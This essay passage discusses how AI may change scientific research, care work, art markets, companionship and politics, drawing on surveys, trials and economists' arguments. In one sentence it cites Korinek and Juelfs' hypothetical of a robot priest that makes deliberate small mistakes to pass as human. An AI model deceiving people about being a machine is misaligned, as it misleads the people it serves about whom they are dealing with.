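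A backlog can even be useful if AI helps scientists choose from it. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments a year. If one idea in 20 is right, it can expect one discovery a year. If AI ranked the ideas well enough that three of the 20 tested were right, the laboratory would make three discoveries with the same equipment. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can do this kind of ranking. However, about half of the scientists said AI was pushing their own work towards safer projects, so the extra discoveries might be less important.

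In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT through an OpenAI plan for researchers. In an accompanying survey, 98 per cent of those who answered expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who signed up for such a plan are unlikely to be a neutral sample. Reading and writing also made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages, and help with these tasks does little to shorten waits for the laboratory.

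### Fifteenfold in statistics, threefold in biology

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who wrote about weak links) has tried to quantify these differences between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back the rest of the work. In November 2026, Jones, Johannes Hermle, Lukas Althoff and colleagues applied this approach to many sciences in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026).

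Anthropic used language models to sort 207,049 research sessions with Claude by field and task, without keeping the content of the conversations. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* ("Anthropic's report analysing 200,000 scientific research sessions"), reports that collecting data takes up 28.6 per cent of research time but only about 12 per cent of sessions, while writing takes up 16 per cent of the time and 32 per cent of sessions in the Claude chatbot and its office agent. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks at which language models should be least capable, which includes most of the physical ones.

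The researchers then estimated how much each field's output could grow on a constant budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the results.

| Field | Output if scientists widely adopted today's AI | Output if AI did all non-physical research |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times today's | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3–4 times |
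| Biology | – | 3–4 times |

Chemists and biologists gain less because they spend about 40 per cent of their research time on physical work. The weak-link formula gives a similar answer, with output rising 3.7-fold if AI took over 60 per cent of the work, everyone moved to the other 40 per cent and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) was 0.3.

The researchers present these figures as scenarios, and none of the gains has happened yet. The model largely leaves out the cost of equipment and materials, which would rise if a laboratory ran four times as many experiments. It also leaves out the quality of the hypotheses. In a test on 5,000 invented conversations, the sorting software picked the right field 83 per cent of the time but the right task only 69 per cent of the time. However, the overall patterns barely changed when the researchers kept only the sessions classified with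 high confidence.

A subtler problem is that the model measures researchers' working hours, and an experiment can take far longer than the work it requires. As with Amodei's rounds of animal experiments, a fourfold rise in biology's output could therefore mean that four times as many projects finish each year, but each takes almost as long as before.

Even so, a threefold rise in biology would be enormous by the standards of research policy and is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will mainly transform software. The much larger gains in statistics and computer science support a weaker version of that view, that AI will change digital work considerably more than everything else.

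### Delay or ceiling

Most of the physical limits that could cap AI's impact will probably ease as AI improves. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories where machines run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. If such laboratories cut the physical share of a biologist's work from 40 to 20 per cent, the same weak-link calculation would give a tenfold gain instead of a 3.7-fold one. They are still a long way from that. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that researchers can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The equipment can also be too expensive for many laboratories.

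Some waiting can't be automated. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, doctors have to watch people for ten years. They could stop sooner if a blood test reliably predicted the outcome, but somebody would first have to follow patients long enough to show that it did. Later trials of similar treatments could then be much shorter, so the limit is strictest for the first treatments of a new kind.

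The number of volunteers is closer to a hard limit. Testing ten times as many promising drugs would require roughly ten times as many patients, unless AI also made the drugs more effective or weeded out the failures before trials. Hospitals could recruit far more patients with common illnesses than they do now, but for a disease that affects a few hundred people worldwide, researchers might have enough patients to test only one or two drugs at a time, however many good ones AI had designed.

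On the whole, the evidence suggests that physical limits will delay AI's effects much more than they will cap them, but the delay could be very long. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, robots won't be cheaper than people for even a tenth of tasks until about 2066. The prediction that AI will remake nearly everything within a decade therefore depends on robot prices falling much faster than they have, and so far there is much better evidence of a sharp acceleration in software than in the fall of robot prices.

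## Care, politics, art and private life

Cheap robots would change how firms do physical work, but people spend most of their waking hours on unpaid activities. For its *American Time Use Survey* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked roughly 6,100 people aged 15 and over what they had done the day before. In 2025 the average American slept for nine hours a day and spent the other fifteen as follows.

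| Activity | Hours a day | Share of waking time |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure and sport | 5.16 | 34% |
| *within it:* television | 2.61 | 17% |
| *within it:* socialising | 0.58 | 4% |
| *within it:* sport and exercise | 0.34 | 2% |
| Paid work, including the commute | 3.32 | 22% |
| Housework, cooking and repairs | 1.99 | 13% |
| Eating and drinking | 1.21 | 8% |
| Washing, dressing and other personal care | 0.77 | 5% |
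| Shopping and appointments | 0.69 | 5% |
| Looking after other people | 0.64 | 4% |
| Education | 0.44 | 3% |
| Worship, volunteering and civic duties | 0.28 | 2% |
| Calls, messages and everything else | 0.46 | 3% |

The figure for work is low because it includes weekends, students and pensioners. But even people aged 35 to 44, who work the most, average 4.8 hours a day, a little under a third of their waking time. If AI did every paid job, how people spent the rest of their waking time would still be an open question.

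The survey also shows how much private life can change in ten years. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of people who socialised on a given day fell from 38 to 30 per cent, while the average time spent on games and computers for fun rose from 25 to 37 minutes. These figures don't show that screens kept people from their friends. Interviewers record only the main activity, so a long talk over dinner counts as eating, and a government shutdown left a six-week gap in the 2025 diaries.

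### Ability, preference and standing

Someone might expect care, politics and family life to stay in human hands for any of three reasons. AI may be unable to do the work. People may want a person to do it, even if AI could. Or perhaps only a person has the standing to do it, as with casting a vote, consenting to an operation, judging a defendant or forgiving an insult.

| | Could AI do it? | Do people want a person? | Does it take a person's standing? |
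|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Little of the physical work so far | Often, especially when frightened | Partly, since the law requires a licence |
| Chess champion | Yes, and far better | Yes | Yes, the title is for people |
| Judge | Perhaps, in many cases | Opinions would differ | Yes, under present law |
| Parent | Some tasks, such as help with homework | Yes, and one particular person | Yes, for decisions about the child |
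| Priest | It can answer questions and write sermons | It depends on the believer | In many churches, for the sacraments |

AI's inability to do a job is the least reliable of these protections. Economists used to think machines could do only routine tasks. Because that proved wrong, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* warns against drawing any fixed line between what machines can and cannot do. Nurses are safe from replacement in 2026 largely because robots are clumsy and expensive. If that changed, patients' wishes would matter much more, and those wishes might be mixed. Some people would rather have a machine wash them but want a person beside them when they are dying.

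Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep only because customers prefer a human. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They argue that such jobs depend on three assumptions:

- People can tell the difference. A robot priest with a deep understanding of people might make small deliberate mistakes in order to pass as human.
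- People still prefer a person when the machine's record is as good or better.
- People have enough income, from wages or from capital, to pay for one another's services.

Judging is a good test of whether people would still prefer a human if AI had a better record. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that AI judges might be more accurate and more humane than human ones, without the bias and inconsistency of today's courts. A defendant facing ten years in prison might well choose the AI. But a ruling is binding because the law gives a particular person the office of judge, and a more accurate program has no such authority unless legislators grant it.

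Legislators could give a machine the standing of a judge, so that role is only as secure as the law. Forgiveness is more secure. If a man insults his sister, only she can forgive him, and no statute could transfer that power to a machine or another person. Parenthood depends partly on law and partly on who the parent is. Courts sometimes transfer legal responsibility for a child to another adult, but a child who wants her mother will not accept a better-qualified substitute.

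Even when only a person has the standing to perform an act, AI can do the thinking that leads up to it. A judge can sign a ruling that AI drafted, and a voter can follow a chatbot's advice. People already bring spiritual doubts and questions about the meaning of life to chatbots, according to *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' own accounts. A believer who does this might still want a priest at a funeral but stop asking the priest for advice. The number of priests and judges could therefore stay the same while AI took over much of their influence.

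### Chess since 1997

Chess players have lived with better machines for longer than almost anyone else. The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the best programs have long been too strong for any human. People did not lose interest in chess, and the website Chess.com grew from 100 million members in December 2022 to 250 million a little over three years later, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). That is the company's own count, and it surely includes many people who have stopped playing. Top players can still earn a good living. Magnus Carlsen won $250,000 at a single tournament in 2025.

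This is good evidence that a human activity can flourish even when machines do it better. It is weaker evidence about jobs, because nearly all of those members play for fun. Chess is also a contest between people, and getting help from a computer is cheating, so spectators hardly care how strong computers are.

In most paid work, customers care more about the result than about whether a person provides it. A taxi passenger mainly wants to arrive, and the economist Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, expects nearly everyone to prefer driverless taxis eventually. Nursing is a mixed case. A patient may value a nurse's company at night but not mind whether a person or a machine changes the drip, as long as it is done correctly.

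### Whether human work becomes a luxury

Some economists think a preference for work done by people could support a large part of the future economy. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, where part of a product's value is that a person provided it. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2025) suggests that people may choose to value music, art and sport that involve other people.

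Imas starts from the decline of farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. If AI makes most other goods cheap, as machines did with food, people will again have money left over, and he thinks they will spend much of it on services provided by other people. In research he cites, rising incomes account for over three-quarters of such shifts between industries and changing prices for about a quarter. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

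He also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. That is one company's decision, and baristas also make the coffee. His more important evidence is that care, education, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, about three in ten workers.

Trammell gives a simple model of how human work could take over the economy even if people cared little for it. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work that people enjoy for its own sake, such as concerts. A person's satisfaction is:

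u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work at most 1. But prices depend on how much people want one more of something, and the more machine-made goods people have, the less they want another. If the quantity of human work (L) stays at 1 because the population doesn't grow, human work receives 9 per cent of all spending when the quantity of machine-made goods (K) is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10.

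Trammell then argues that his own case will probably fail, because inventors keep adding goods that people did not know they wanted. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and end up spending nearly everything on singers. Instead, later generations got cars and telephones. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 per cent of American output, and wages in the sector less than 0.6 per cent.

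He adds that human services take time as well as money. Going to the theatre takes up an evening, and if other entertainment became good enough, people might turn down even a free ticket. People have only about five hours of leisure a day, so new entertainment mostly has to replace other leisure activities.

Imas answers that he expects the relational sector to remain substantial, but does not expect labour to keep its present share of all income. Trammell's history seems most convincing for entertainment, where a recording or a game can replace a performer. Spending on nursing and teaching has not collapsed in the same way, but Trammell attributes this to machines being unable to do the work. We therefore cannot tell from past spending how many people would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot were just as good. One reader of his essay objected that human presence is the whole point of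 many such services, and that a version without it would be a different service. That is surely true of some therapy and much childcare, but less obviously true of nursing.

### Company from a chatbot

Many people have already tried AI for companionship, though friendship might seem among the last things they would accept from a machine. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT rather than one designed as a companion.

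Some studies suggest that talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot than just before, on average over seven days. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites two other studies in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as much as human contact did. But relief straight after a conversation may not last. In the week-long study, loneliness also fell gradually among people who had no chatbot, and the paper suggests that the daily questions may have felt like care.

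Randomised trials lasting two weeks or more have mostly found no lasting benefit from chatbots for loneliness. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-year students at the start of their first term. Every day for two weeks, they either texted a student they did not know, chatted with a supportive bot named Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by around 9 per cent among those who texted a person, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

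Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the students missed the chance to give something back. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel known. Students also meet new people all the time, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says AI companions might still help more isolated people, such as the elderly.

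*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chatbot conversations with three weeks of word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people among the 183 participants. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

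Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial of how a chatbot's warmth affects its users. They adjusted the internal calculations of one AI model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to extremely friendly. Each of 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

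People liked the warm versions less over time but became more attached to them. They felt sadder when the conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future than people who used the cold versions. They also felt better understood, which counts somewhat against Epley's view, though this feeling faded over the month. The two groups did not differ in emotional health or loneliness. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while enjoying it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

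*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for an average of 12 months. Those who stayed heavily involved had lower well-being, and less time with other people accounted for most of the link. The link was weak, since a user whose involvement was one standard deviation above average spent only about 0.15 standard deviations less time with people in person. Only 439 of the 1,182 users who began the study answered the second survey. The causation may also run the other way, with lonely people turning to chatbots because their friends have already drifted away.

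These results do little to support the idea that AI can replace friends. They are also poor evidence that private life will stay the same, because people often spend a lot of time on things that do them little good. If a third of adults have tried AI companionship even though most trials have found no lasting benefit, a better version could take up much more of their time.

### When readers know who wrote it

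Sales of books and pictures show how much the preference for human work depends on knowing who made it. Todd reports that about 20 per cent of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated, and that they bring in about 10 per cent of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. On average, then, each earns a little under half as much as other books. However, the threshold is low enough to include books that are nearly three-quarters human-written, and some buyers may not have known that AI was involved.

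The readers who tended to prefer AI prose to that of famous authors in the *New York Times* quiz judged short extracts without knowing which were written by AI. Imas and Graelin Mandel instead told people how much AI had contributed to an art print before they bid for it. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a person, but 21 per cent to one made by AI. Imas thinks people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, even if only one copy exists.

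The two results are compatible. Many readers enjoy AI's writing as much as a famous author's, but bidders still treat human work as more special when they know a person made it. A market for human work therefore needs some way to prove who made it. Korinek and Juelfs assume that people can tell the difference. Chess has officials who enforce rules against computer help, while novelists can only ask readers to trust that they wrote their own books.

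The experiment with prints leaves much open because it measured the extra value of owning the only copy, which matters for a picture but hardly at all for a paperback. Americans read for only 16 minutes a day on average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes*, and watch television for over two and a half hours. Whether people care who wrote what they are consuming therefore probably matters more to most people's evenings in the case of television series than novels.

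### Change without automation

All of this assumes that AI changes a part of life by doing what people do there. But technologies have often changed private life indirectly. The industrial revolution changed child-rearing and religious life by moving work out of the home and families into towns. Laws eventually took children out of the mills and put them in school. Families that left their villages also left the parish church and the neighbours who noticed whether they attended.

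Diane Coyle (2026), in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, uses printing to make a related point about growth. A scribe took about two years to finish an illuminated manuscript, and Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. A scribe in 1450 might have predicted that printing would become the main source of economic growth. Printing now makes up 0.5 per cent of British output, although it contributed to a century of religious wars, the Scientific Revolution and mass literacy.

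Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting needs that people still have, so a technology's share of the economy shrinks once it has made something cheap and plentiful. Electricity generation, for example, is only about 2 per cent of British output. She expects growth after AI to come increasingly from trust, human relationships and handmade goods.

Her examples are more convincing than her prediction. They show that something can make up a small share of output and still have an enormous effect on how people live, so we can't infer how far AI will reach from software's small share. But they don't show where the next unmet needs will be. People might want more company and craftsmanship, as Coyle and Imas expect, or longer lives and better games.

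If AI changes private life in this indirect way, it will most likely do so through information, which requires no robots or changes in the law. Printed Bibles let people read scripture for themselves, which weakened the authority of priests without replacing them. Chatbots could similarly weaken the authority of doctors, teachers and parents, since a teenager can now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked an adult or not asked at all. This has already begun, as practical guidance is one of the main uses of ChatGPT. Nobody has yet measured the effect on families.

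Free time is a less certain way for AI to change private life. If AI halved paid work, the average American would gain about 1.7 hours a day. Pensioners give some idea of how people might use it. Americans aged 65 and over have around seven hours of leisure a day, compared with five for the whole population, but socialise for only about 34 minutes, almost the same as everyone else. Poor health and bereavement explain some of this, so younger people might use the time differently. Still, there is reason to doubt that people would automatically see more of their friends.

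Better entertainment could also change families by competing with children for people's time. Trammell relays an argument that people have fewer children partly because raising a child is about as enjoyable as it ever was, while the alternatives have improved. If so, AI could lead fewer people to become parents, even if it does none of the work of raising children.

Money would matter more if AI took over much of the paid work, which it had not done by late 2026. Korinek and Juelfs think people with low productivity and little job satisfaction should then be the first to stop working, and that everyone should receive a basic income. They acknowledge that work also gives people identity, structure and social contact, and conjecture that society could find better ways to provide these. Much depends on whether they are right, because losing a job can affect people's marriages and towns as well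 as their finances.

A person's standing seems to offer the most protection in politics, since only citizens can vote. But AI could change how parties campaign for those votes. Trammell points out that success in some activities, including marketing, lawsuits, war and political persuasion, depends on doing more than one's rivals. Making these activities cheaper may just lead everyone to do more of them. If every party could afford a patient, well-informed canvasser for each voter, voters would hear far more argument, but no party would necessarily gain.

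The distribution of power could change more if machines did most of the work. Trammell expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero in the very long run, which could concentrate influence among the machines' owners. Korinek and Juelfs note that governments would have to raise more of their taxes from sources other than wages. Governments would also depend less on their citizens' work. People could still vote, but they could no longer put pressure on a government or an employer by striking.
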